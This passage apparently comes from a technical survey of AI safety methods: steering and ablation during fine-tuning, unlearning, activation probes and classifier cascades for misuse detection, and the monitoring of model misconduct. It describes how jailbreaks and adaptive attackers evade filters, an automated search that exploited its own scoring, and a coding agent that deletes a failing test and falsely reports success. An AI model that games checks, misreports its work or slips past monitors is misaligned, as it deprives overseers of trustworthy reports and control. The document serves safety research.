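Without steering, training changes the weights to produce the whole trait. At ε = 2 the vector already produces it, so training doesn't push the weights towards the trait. At ε = 3 the vector produces too much of the trait, so training changes the weights to counteract it, and when the vector is removed the model has less of the trait than before training. This would explain how the method can weaken a trait the model already had.

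Measurements by Grant and colleagues on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, fit this account fairly well. Evil training data pushed the activations towards the evil direction when there was no steering, but away from it when the vector was added at ε = 2. The error on the training data was lowest at about ε = 0.75, close to where the push changed sign, but protection kept improving well past that point. The trained model's evil score, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 63 at ε = 1 to 33 at ε = 2 and 3 at ε = 9. A random vector of the same length gave almost no protection, so the effect doesn't come from just any disturbance to the model.

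This account is incomplete, though. The researchers also tried deleting the part of the gradient that lies along the evil direction, without steering. This should have blocked the trait if the model could learn it only through that direction, but the model scored 89.6, compared with 90.0 after ordinary training. The model can evidently learn the trait in other ways. Deleting the same part of the gradient while steering weakened the protection but didn't eliminate it.

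### How well preventative steering works

Grant and colleagues found large effects for some traits and very small ones for others. Steering at ε = 2 reduced the final evil score from 34 to 1 on moderately evil data and from 92 to 33 on intensely evil data. When they continued training a model that was already evil, its final evil score was 61 points lower with steering than without. The hallucination score fell only from 99 to 86.

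Steering can also block things the model was supposed to learn. In one test, the researchers wrote all the evil training answers in capital letters. A model trained without steering used capitals 99% of the time, while one trained with steering at ε = 2 used them about half the time. Stronger steering blocked nearly all of the evil behaviour and most of the capitals.

*Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, by Chen and Arditi (2025), tested the method on hallucination caused by teaching a model new facts. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, which also made it more likely to hallucinate. Their explanation is that training on new facts resembles training on invented ones, because the model had no basis for stating either. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%. With enough preventative steering to return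 hallucination to its original level, accuracy was 79%. Subtracting the vector when running the trained model also removed the extra hallucination, but accuracy fell to 37%. Preventative steering had almost no effect on scores on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge.

Chen and Arditi got a much better result for hallucination than Grant and colleagues did on the same model. They steered at every layer instead of one and trained on different data, and either difference could explain the gap.

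An independent audit suggests that steering can change a model's safety even when its MMLU score holds steady. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) steered one layer in three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. MMLU and coherence hardly changed, but compliance with harmful requests did. With the strongest hallucination steering, the success rate of attacks from a standard benchmark fell from 61% to 22% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 72% to 4% on Qwen2.5 7B, while hallucination stayed at 70% or more on every model. Much of the fall in attack success may come from restoring refusals that the hallucination training data had weakened.

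Sycophancy steering had smaller and less consistent effects. On Llama, success on the same attacks rose from 8% to 12%, while compliance with unsafe requests on another benchmark fell slightly. On Qwen2.5 14B, attack success showed no net change, but compliance on the other benchmark rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller changes could be noise. Even so, a developer who checked only one safety benchmark could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

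### Comparison with simpler defences

Kaczér and colleagues compared preventative steering with methods that don't need a direction. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly harmful answers in four domains (code, law, medicine and security), then measured both emergent misalignment (the spread of bad behaviour to unrelated questions) and whether the model still learned the narrow task. The second measurement matters because a method can prevent misalignment by preventing all learning, as Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inoculation Adapters*.

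Averaged over the four domains, the results were:

| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the trained domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Penalty for drifting from the original model | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
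| 5% randomly chosen benign data | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| 5% selected benign data | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

Inoculation prompting is similar to preventative steering but uses a prompt. The developer instructs the model to behave badly during training ("You are an evil, malicious assistant") and removes the instruction afterwards. The researchers selected the benign data in the last row by finding answers to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did, then excluding refusals.

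Preventative steering reduced general misalignment the most and kept answers more coherent than the added data did. The added data was nearly as effective and let the model learn the narrow task fully, whereas steering interfered with that task in three of the four domains. In law, for example, the rate of misaligned answers dropped from 23% to 4%.

Performance doesn't drop this way on every task. On a question-answering test in Faroese, a language the model barely knew, training with the evil vector gave 49% accuracy, compared with 42% for ordinary training. But the vector did hurt reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised a smaller model's accuracy on maths problems from 66% to 91%. With the evil vector added, accuracy stayed at 66% at a strength of 1 and fell to 38% at a strength of 5. This is probably because the model trains on its own answers in reinforcement learning,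 and steering makes those answers worse. Inoculation prompting and adding benign data didn't cause this problem.

Kaczér and colleagues conclude that carefully selected benign data is currently the best defence overall. For supervised fine-tuning, the results are close enough to justify trying both benign data and preventative steering. For reinforcement learning, their small experiment gives a good reason to avoid preventative steering.

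### Removing a direction during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) takes the opposite approach and removes the unwanted concept's directions while the model trains. If the columns of U are unit vectors at right angles that span those directions, each activation becomes

h′ = h − UUᵀh

With a single direction, this is the same projection as in the anger example. Riché and colleagues explain that CAFT applies it in both the forward pass, which produces the predictions, and the backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights. Later layers can't use the concept to fit the data, so strengthening it wouldn't reduce the training loss. The developer removes the projection when training ends.

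Researchers can choose the directions by looking through SAE features for ones with an undesirable meaning. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), the original CAFT study by Casademunt and colleagues reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold on two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B. But each new model needs its own SAE and someone to interpret the features. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* instead proposes stopping training earlier, which requires no access to the model's internals, and tests this on models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters.

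CAFT did less well in a broader comparison. Riché and colleagues built nine tasks in which the training data showed a trait they wanted and one they didn't. In one, they trained the model on reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French, and wanted it to pick up the French without becoming generally misaligned. On average, CAFT gave a worse trade-off between the two traits than preventative steering or inoculation prompting. The rankings varied a lot between tasks and the margins of error were wide, so these results don't rule CAFT out for a particular problem.

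The researchers' own method, an inoculation adapter, had the best average trade-offs. They train a small set of extra weights to produce only the unwanted trait, attach these weights and keep them fixed while the model learns the real task, and then discard them. This follows the same logic as preventative steering but needs only examples of the trait. It worked in all three tasks where a prompt couldn't bring the trait out, for example because a safety-trained model refused to write hate speech, while preventative steering worked in two.

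### Unlearning by disrupting activations

Sometimes a developer wants to remove a body of knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) does this by fine-tuning the model so that its activations become useless on that subject. It needs a forget set of texts about the dangerous subject and a retain set of ordinary texts. The loss at a chosen layer has two terms:

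L_forget = average over the forget set of ‖h − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over the retain set of ‖h − h_original‖²

L = L_forget + α·L_retain

Here u is a random unit vector, c scales it, and h_original is the activation of the unchanged model. The forget term pulls every activation on dangerous text towards the same scaled random vector. The retain term keeps activations on other text close to h_original.

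For example, let u be (0.6, 0.8) and c be 5, so the target is (3, 4). If a forget-set token has the activation (1, 0), its loss is 2² + 4² = 20. If a retain-set activation has moved from (0.5, 1) to (0.5, 1.2), its loss is 0.2² = 0.04. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) sets α to 1,200. With that value, the small movement adds 48 to the total loss, so training strongly discourages it.

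That paper reports results for RMU on Zephyr-7B, an open model. After RMU, the model scored between 28% and 29% on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. It still scored 56.9% on MMLU. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) also describes RMU as able to reduce hazardous biology scores without greatly reducing MMLU scores.

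MMLU covers many subjects, so it can miss damage to knowledge close to the removed subject. A text on dangerous viruses contains a lot of ordinary biology, and the forget term disrupts the activations of every token in the text. In the data used for *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, the forget set and a retain set from the same field shared 20.8% of their single words for biology and 27.5% for cybersecurity. To address this overlap, the paper's method misdirects selected features instead of the whole activation. Conditional clamping, which is also selective, fixes chosen SAE features at a set value under certain conditions. It avoids retraining, but the SAE has to run alongside the model.

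*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) questions whether the activations need to collapse to a single point at all. To continue a dangerous text, a model needs activations that carry information about the next token. The paper's method, PINT, removes only that information. Its forget term is

HSIC(Z, X)

where Z is the activation after part of a forget-set text and X is the token that comes next. HSIC is a standard measure of statistical dependence, and it is close to zero when one variable reveals nothing about the other. The paper proves that

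HSIC(Z, X) ≤ K × L_forget

where L_forget is RMU's forget loss and K depends on how the dependence is measured and on how common the most frequent token is. Driving RMU's loss to zero therefore also removes the dependence, because activations that are all identical can't indicate which token follows. The reverse doesn't hold. Under PINT, activations can still differ from one another, for example by language or writing style, as long as the differences don't help predict the next token. In principle that requires less disruption.

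The most direct alternative to unlearning is to leave the dangerous texts out of the training data. *Forget What Comes Next* treats this as the standard to aim for on some of its benchmarks, comparing the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set. But a developer may discover the problem only after training, and retraining a large model takes an enormous amount of compute, whereas unlearning can start from the finished model.

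### Whether the changes last

A model that can't answer questions about a subject may still hold some of the knowledge in its weights. Later fine-tuning can bring back part of what methods like RMU appear to have removed, so a developer who releases the weights shouldn't treat unlearning as permanent. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports that the knowledge is harder to restore if the developer then trains another model to imitate the unlearned one, which requires an additional training run.

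Changes to broad behaviour have a similar weakness. A developer can build a steering direction permanently into the weights instead of adding it at run time. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) tested the effect of further fine-tuning on such models. The steered behaviour sometimes largely disappeared, although training had reversed at most 0.79% of the change to the weights. Apparently, the fine-tuned model produced the old behaviour in another way. Checking that the edit is still in place therefore cannot replace testing the behaviour again after each round of training.

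Simpler methods can also look more successful than they are. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that mixing in benign data, fine-tuning on good behaviour afterwards and inoculation prompting could all leave a model that did well on standard tests but misbehaved in contexts resembling the original bad data. Kaczér and colleagues measured general misalignment with a standard set of questions, so their figures for added benign data may be too favourable. Riché and colleagues found that after inoculation prompting, some prompts triggered misbehaviour, including ones that told the model *not* to be evil. They found no such triggers in the same tests with their basic inoculation adapter.

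### Evidence from released models

The tests of preventative steering and CAFT described here used open models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. Orgad and colleagues observe that alignment in practice still relies on fine-tuning and data curation, and the public evidence from 2026 is consistent with this.

The closest result from a production setting is for inoculation prompting, which shares its logic with preventative steering but uses only a prompt. Riché and colleagues report that a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues found that the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in production reinforcement learning, where models had become misaligned by learning to cheat on their tasks.

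Anthropic's documented use of interpretability is mainly for diagnosis. Lindsey says that finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour is one of the interpretability team's main current tasks. The language-switching case is an example, but it involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and once someone has found faulty data of that kind, a developer can repair it by ordinary means.

After a cybersecurity incident involving Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic searched the model's training for the source of biased reasoning the model had shown, but couldn't identify a single root cause. It found that such reasoning had become less common across its production models over time, and tentatively credits updated environments for reinforcement learning and alignment training.

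## Filtering live traffic with activation probes

Retraining rarely removes every harmful behaviour, and people keep finding new prompts that bring out those that remain. Developers of the most capable models therefore monitor live conversations, often with a second language model that reads the text. These text classifiers can be accurate, but they take a lot of compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's first system of this kind added 23% to the compute for running the model.

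A probe takes far less computation than running a second model, because it reads activations that the main model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the smaller Gemma 3 4B on the same token needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Reflection AI have published designs for misuse probes, which detect harmful use by people. Most of these probes target cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Detecting a model's own misconduct raises different problems.

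### From labelled data to a decision

To train a probe, a developer starts with examples labelled harmful or harmless. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with only about 3,200 prompts. Besides ordinary chat, the harmless examples should include "hard negatives", such as a question about how a famous data breach happened. Otherwise, the probe may learn to flag any mention of security.

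Probes can be trained on labels for whole conversations or for parts of them. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) divided long coding sessions into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and used a language model to label over a million of them. It scored probes from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect), counting only false positive rates up to 10%. In one matched comparison, a probe trained on chunk labels scored 0.900 at finding harmful requests, compared with 0.641 for a probe trained with one label per conversation. But the second probe was slightly better at detecting whether a conversation contained any harm (0.958 against 0.947). Chunk labels therefore suit a probe that must interrupt a response at the right moment, while conversation labels may be enough for one that flags accounts for review.

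The developer then chooses a layer, usually by training probes at several and comparing them on validation data. Kramár and colleagues read a layer halfway through the model. Cunningham and colleagues concatenated the activations from every layer and found that using fewer layers let more attacks through.

The simplest probe scores token j with a dot product, as in the anger example:

sⱼ = w·xⱼ + b

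where xⱼ is the token's activation and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A million-token input produces a million scores, and the probe has to combine them into one score S for the whole input. If S is above a threshold, the system might refuse the request, stop a response partway through, record the conversation for review or pass it to a stronger classifier.

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on validation data. Wrongly flagging ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missing an attack 5, and wrongly flagging a hard negative 2. With these weights, flagging one more percentage point of ordinary traffic is as bad as missing ten more percentage points of attacks. They weighted ordinary traffic this heavily because attacks are rare.

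### Five ways to combine the scores

The most obvious method is to take the mean:

S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

A moving average gives recent tokens more weight. It updates a running value E after each token, starting from zero, and S is the highest value that E reaches:

Eⱼ = α·sⱼ + (1 − α)·Eⱼ₋₁

Kramár and colleagues used α = 0.5, so each new token counts as much as everything before it.

An attention probe learns which tokens matter. It passes each activation through a small MLP to get yⱼ, then uses two learned vectors. The query q sets a token's weight, and the value v sets its score:

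S = Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)

With several heads, each with its own q and v, the probe adds up their results.

A MultiMax probe drops the averaging and takes the highest-scoring token for each head:

S = sum over heads h of maxⱼ (v_h·yⱼ)

A rolling-mean attention probe applies the attention formula to every short window of tokens (ten tokens by default) and takes the highest result.

The choice of how to combine token scores matters most when a short harmful passage sits inside a long input. Suppose that 20 harmful tokens each score 5, every other token scores −1, and the threshold is 0. In a 25-token request, the mean is (100 − 5)/25 = 3.8, so the probe flags it. In a 10,000-token request containing the same passage, the mean is about −0.99, so the probe misses it. An entirely harmless input would score almost the same, at −1.

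The table gives each method's result with a single head, assuming the attention probes give each harmful token 20 times the weight of any other. The last column is for a harmless input in which one stray token scores 5.

| Method | 20 harmful tokens in 1,000 | 20 harmful tokens in 10,000 | 1 stray token in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.88 | −0.99 | −1.00 |
| Moving average | 5.00 | 5.00 | 2.00 |
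| Attention | 0.74 | −0.77 | −1.00 |
| MultiMax | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Rolling-mean attention | 5.00 | 5.00 | −0.40 |

Attention helps less as the input gets longer. The harmful tokens have 29% of the total weight in the 1,000-token input but only 4% in the longer one, because the small weights of thousands of other tokens add up. MultiMax and the moving average aren't affected by input length, which also makes them vulnerable to a single stray score. The rolling probe avoids both problems here, but it would flag the input if the stray token also attracted 20 times the usual weight, because that token's window would then score about 3.1.

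### Results on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained nearly all their probes on short prompts and tested them on, among other things, very long ones. These were mostly computer code, often close to a million tokens, and some had a harmful request inserted at the start, at the end or before the last block of code. The errors follow the pattern of the toy example:

| Method | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Overall test error |
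|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, trained on long inputs | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| Rolling-mean attention probe (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reading the text | 55.41% | 0.2% | 3.71% |
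| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the text | 13.42% | 0.2% | 2.21% |

The overall error is a weighted average across nine test sets, which also include short prompts, conversations with several turns and known jailbreaks.

Training on long inputs fixed the attention probe, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The activations for so many million-token inputs don't fit in the processors' memory, so the training system has to keep moving them in and out. The rolling-mean probe had nearly the same overall error without that expense, and the researchers selected it for their later experiments. The saving recurs with each new model, because a probe is specific to one model's activations.

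The researchers also used AlphaEvolve to search for probe designs automatically. In this system, a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on those that score best. Starting from an attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs. The last one had a test error of 2.53%, statistically indistinguishable from that of the rolling-mean probe. In both of the designs that the researchers examined closely, AlphaEvolve had independently produced something like MultiMax.

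The search also exploited flaws in its own scoring. Some of its early progress seems to have come from lucky random initialisations of the probes, so the researchers began averaging over several runs. In a related search for adversarial prompts, AlphaEvolve found inputs that crashed the test servers, because the scoring counted a missing response as a success. Automating this kind of work requires test data that the search never optimises against.

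### Probes compared with text classifiers

In tests by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro had lower error rates (2.04% and 2.21%) than a version of the researchers' rolling probe (2.50%) and the probe they selected (2.64%). Only Flash-Lite did worse than the probes. These results don't support the researchers' statement that the rolling probe version "outperforms all LLMs". Elsewhere they describe their best probes as comparable to Flash and Pro at over 10,000 times lower cost, which is fair given the wide margins of error.

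The overall figure also combines very different results for different kinds of input. The selected probe missed 2.41% of known jailbreaks, compared with 8.74% for Flash, and wrongly flagged about half as many short hard negatives as Flash did. But it missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, compared with 14% for Flash.

Reflection AI's results are more favourable to probes. Its Iris Cyber Probe guards a model called Beam and updates a small internal state after every token, somewhat like a moving average that weights each new token according to what it is. Alfano and colleagues set the probe's threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, and it detected 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test data. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model instructed to apply the same policy, detected 72.7%.

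The gap is smaller than it looks. When Alfano and colleagues counted whole conversations instead of chunks, the probe detected 94.1% of the harmful ones and Kimi K3 detected 92.6%. The labels also favour the probe, because the same process labelled both the training and the test data, using several calls to a language model for each chunk, and the probe could learn that process's labelling patterns. Kimi K3 had only a prompt and one call per chunk.

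Text classifiers did better when the data looked less like the probe's training data. On isolated requests from a separate cybersecurity benchmark, all three language models tested outperformed the probe at low false positive rates. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions by real users, the probe flagged 0.56% and the language models flagged at most 0.09%, although the language models evaluated each session as a whole and the probe evaluated it token by token. A probe's lead on one kind of traffic may not carry over to another.

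### Other things to detect

In 2025, McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes interactions, in which the text suggests that something could go seriously wrong for someone. A question about a drug overdose is high-stakes even when the person asking has good intentions, so a flag is a reason to take more care, not to refuse. Trained on synthetic conversations, the probes also worked on real ones and did about as well as medium-sized language models. They were also used as a first stage before a monitor that needs more compute. The rolling-mean probe on Gemini builds on one of their designs, which took the highest average over any window of tokens but gave every token in the window equal weight.

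Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, uses probes to find personal data in messages to its AI agents. Goodfire, an interpretability company, built the probes with Rakuten using SAE features. For privacy reasons, they couldn't train the probes on customers' messages, so they used synthetic text, but the probes had to work on real messages in Japanese and English. Hiding a harmless word is a small nuisance, while missing an address could expose a customer, so a filter like this can reasonably use a lower threshold than one that refuses requests.

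### Why most flags are wrong

Misuse is rare, and this makes even a good detector hard to use. Suppose that 100 requests in a million are harmful. On short prompts, the selected Gemini probe missed 8.58% of attacks and flagged 0.7% of ordinary requests. At those rates:

harmful requests flagged = 100 × (1 − 0.0858) ≈ 91

harmless requests flagged = 999,900 × 0.007 ≈ 6,999

Only about 1 flag in 78 would be correct. If the system refused every flagged request, it would turn away about 7,000 people with legitimate questions to stop 91 attacks. A higher threshold would produce fewer false flags but miss more attacks.

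A review at Anthropic shows how little real misuse a large search can find. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and logging of harmful biological content. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had written in the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate safety testing, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

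### Adding a second stage

A cascade reduces false flags by sending doubtful cases to a better classifier. Suppose Gemini 2.5 Flash checks the 7,090 requests that the probe flags, and the system refuses only those that Flash flags too. On short prompts, Flash missed 8.58% of attacks, coincidentally the same rate as the probe, and wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary requests. If its errors were independent of the probe's, it would flag 84 of the 91 harmful requests and only 21 of the 6,999 harmless ones, so about 80% of the final flags would be correct.

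However, the errors aren't independent. The harmless requests that reach Flash are there because the probe scored them as harmful, so many of them will be close to the line, such as a student's question about a known vulnerability. Flash wrongly flagged 14.09% of the short hard negatives in the tests. If that rate applied to the requests that the probe flags, the results would be much worse:

| System | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
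|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 91 | 6,999 | 1.3% |
| Probe, then Flash, independent errors | 84 | 21 | 80% |
| Probe, then Flash, 14.09% false positives | 84 | 986 | 7.8% |

The second stage still removes six in seven false flags, but multiplying the two false positive rates is not a reliable way to estimate its benefit.

If Flash missed only attacks that the probe had also missed, it would lose none of the 91 that the probe flagged. But Flash can't catch the nine attacks that the probe let through, because it never receives them. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold, which is practical because a false positive at this stage uses some extra compute instead of causing a refusal.

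Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. The system accepts inputs that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the higher one, and sends the rest to a language model such as Flash. To choose the thresholds, they start by sending every input to the language model. They then move the lowest- and highest-scoring inputs to the probe, each time choosing those that add the least error per call saved. Sending about 8% of inputs to Flash gave a lower error than using Flash or the probe alone, and a version that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash still did better than Flash. The margins of error overlap for most of these settings, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

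### Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade for Anthropic that has to classify responses while Claude is still writing them. Each training label covers a whole exchange, so if an exchange starts harmlessly and turns harmful, even its first token is labeled "harmful". Ordinary training on these labels would raise the probe's harm scores for harmless openings.

They deal with this in the loss function. First, they average the probe's scores over a window of 16 tokens to get a smoothed score z̄ₜ, which stops one stray token from dominating. They then weight the error at each position by how harmful the probe considers the text there:

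L = Σₜ wₜ · ℓ(y, z̄ₜ)

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₖ exp(z̄ₖ)

Here y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and ℓ is binary cross-entropy, a standard measure of error for yes-or-no predictions.

Suppose the smoothed scores at three positions are −2, −2 and 3. The third position gets 98.7% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is small because the third score is correctly high and the low scores on the opening add almost nothing. A plain average would have penalised those low scores heavily. If the exchange is harmless, the same weighting gives a loss of about 3 because the probe wrongly gave one position a high score. That penalty is suitable because a single false flag interrupts the response in live use.

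Smoothing and weighting each reduced the success rate of recorded jailbreaks, and combining them reduced it most. In live use, the probe replaces the 16-token window with a moving average, which requires storing only one number between tokens. Anthropic had earlier found that a moving-average probe was among the best first stages for a cascade, cutting costs more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy.

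The probe screens every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines both:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Keeping the probe's score makes sense because the probe and the Haiku classifier make different mistakes. On jailbreak attempts, their rankings of exchanges were less similar than those of two text classifiers, although all three models had trained on similar data. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also stopped more recorded attacks than combining the two text classifiers, and took less compute. The researchers chose the weights for that comparison on the same data they used to measure success, which may slightly inflate the results.

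Anthropic tested the full system in December 2025 on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a shadow deployment where the system made decisions but didn't enforce them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05%. The system used about a fortieth of the compute of an earlier one that ran a single text classifier on every exchange. Anthropic puts the total extra compute at about 1%.

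Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic had published for its first system. The improvement over more recent versions is less clear. In their comparison, the previous generation refused 0.073% of production traffic, and two intermediate systems without probes refused 0.038% and 0.036%, both less than the final system. Under the same assumption of 100 harmful requests per million, the final system would refuse 500 requests per million, at least 400 of them by mistake.

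Red-teamers invited by Anthropic spent about 1,736 hours making 198,000 attempts to break the system and found one serious vulnerability. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to all eight forbidden test questions. The researchers describe this as the strongest result of any system they tested, but one vulnerability is too few to show an improvement over the cascade without probes. Testers had found five in 569,000 attempts on that cascade, a rate that would give between one and two in 198,000. The evidence that probes lower the cost is much stronger than the evidence that they improve protection.

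### Having the model assess its own conversation

Anthropic also uses a method that needs no probe, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). After each response, Claude receives a short hidden instruction to assess the conversation. It then writes a brief report on whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review it.

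Like a probe, self-assessment needs little extra compute because it reuses work the model has already done. While writing a response, a model stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to process the conversation again. A separate classifier has to read the whole conversation, but Claude can reuse its cache and process only the assessment instruction and a few tokens of output. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method, puts the extra compute below 2% on production traffic.

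On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they exclude misuse that both methods missed.

According to 凤凰网, Anthropic tested self-assessment on four model sizes at the same false positive rate, and the share of violations caught rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest. When Anthropic left all examples of cyberattacks or fraud out of the training data, the model still caught nearly as many cases of them. A probe trained for one kind of harm can't be expected to catch other kinds. However, a probe can score every token of a response as the model writes it, while self-assessment comes only after the response is complete.

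A false positive rate of 1% would mean about 10,000 false flags in a million conversations, far too many to act on one by one. Anthropic groups the flags by organisation every night and looks for accounts with several serious ones. Suppose a harmless account has 20 conversations in a day, each with a 1% chance of a false flag. If the errors are independent, the chance of three or more flags is only about 1 in 1,000. An account that misuses the model in all 20 conversations would almost certainly reach three. But the errors won't be fully independent. A security researcher who asks similar questions all day could collect many false flags, so a person still needs to look at the account.

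Anthropic has used this approach to find misuse that its other methods missed. One customer accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Anthropic also found a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to automate scams.

### Attackers who adapt

None of these filters reliably stops an adaptive attacker, who knows that a defence exists and keeps adjusting to get past it. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of such attacks, and cite arguments that doing so may be impossible. Their selected probe missed 42% of the prompts that an automated attacker had disguised, and Flash missed 21%.

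Tests with recorded attacks can make a filter look stronger than it is. Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that had worked against Beam, and their probe reduced the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the probe missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested. The attacker had also received no feedback from the probe, so the test doesn't show what would happen if the attacker could learn from being blocked.

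Human testing can also miss jailbreaks. Participants in the paid programme found no universal jailbreaks for the cascade without probes, but Cunningham and colleagues mention that experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Results from different companies are also hard to compare because there is no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic has proposed a framework for this and invites security researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5.

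Blocking responses shows attackers which attempts failed. When Anthropic tested self-assessment as a live filter, it reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. Running self-assessment in the background avoids giving attackers this signal but lets the first harmful responses through. Anthropic therefore runs it alongside classifiers that can block a response, and uses some of the results to improve those classifiers.

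## Monitoring a model's own misconduct during training and use

The filters described so far detect misuse by users, but a model can also misbehave without being asked to. For example, a coding agent might delete a test it can't pass and report that the work is done. Developers want to catch this during training, when the model could learn to do it more often, and during use, when someone may rely on the false report. A probe can score this kind of behaviour much as it scores harmful requests, but it's harder to decide what to train the probe on.

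### Why misconduct is hard to label

A reviewer can usually tell that a request for malware is harmful by reading it, but whether a model's action is misconduct often depends on what the model represented when it acted. Suppose an agent reports that all the tests passed when two failed. This is an error if the agent misread the log and deception if it represented the failures but left them out, and the transcript could be identical in both cases.

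*Misalignment classifiers*, a forum post, distinguishes misalignment classifiers, which look for transcripts in which a model misbehaves intentionally, from control monitors, which inform decisions such as whether to block an agent's next action. The post argues that misalignment classifiers are harder to test against an adversary. A red team can test a control monitor by choosing a harmful action and seeing whether it gets through. Testing a misalignment classifier requires examples of intentional misconduct, but a model that sabotages code because the red team told it to is arguably just following instructions.

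Real examples are also rare, so researchers often stage them by telling a model to lie or training it to cheat. A probe may then detect the staging instead of the misconduct. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on a small open model's honest and dishonest answers about 12 facts in one domain, such as geography, and tested it on science and history. The probe separated lies from honest answers perfectly in every combination of domains. But the answers followed a template, and the paper warns that the probe may have learned the template's surface structure instead of anything specific to deception. Changing the subject doesn't rule this out because the template stays the same, so a better test would change how the model is led to lie.

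### Why reading the written reasoning may not be enough

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second model can check this chain of thought for signs of cheating. This monitoring works only if the relevant reasoning appears in the text, and two findings suggest it is becoming less dependable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without written reasoning. Lindsey cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol.

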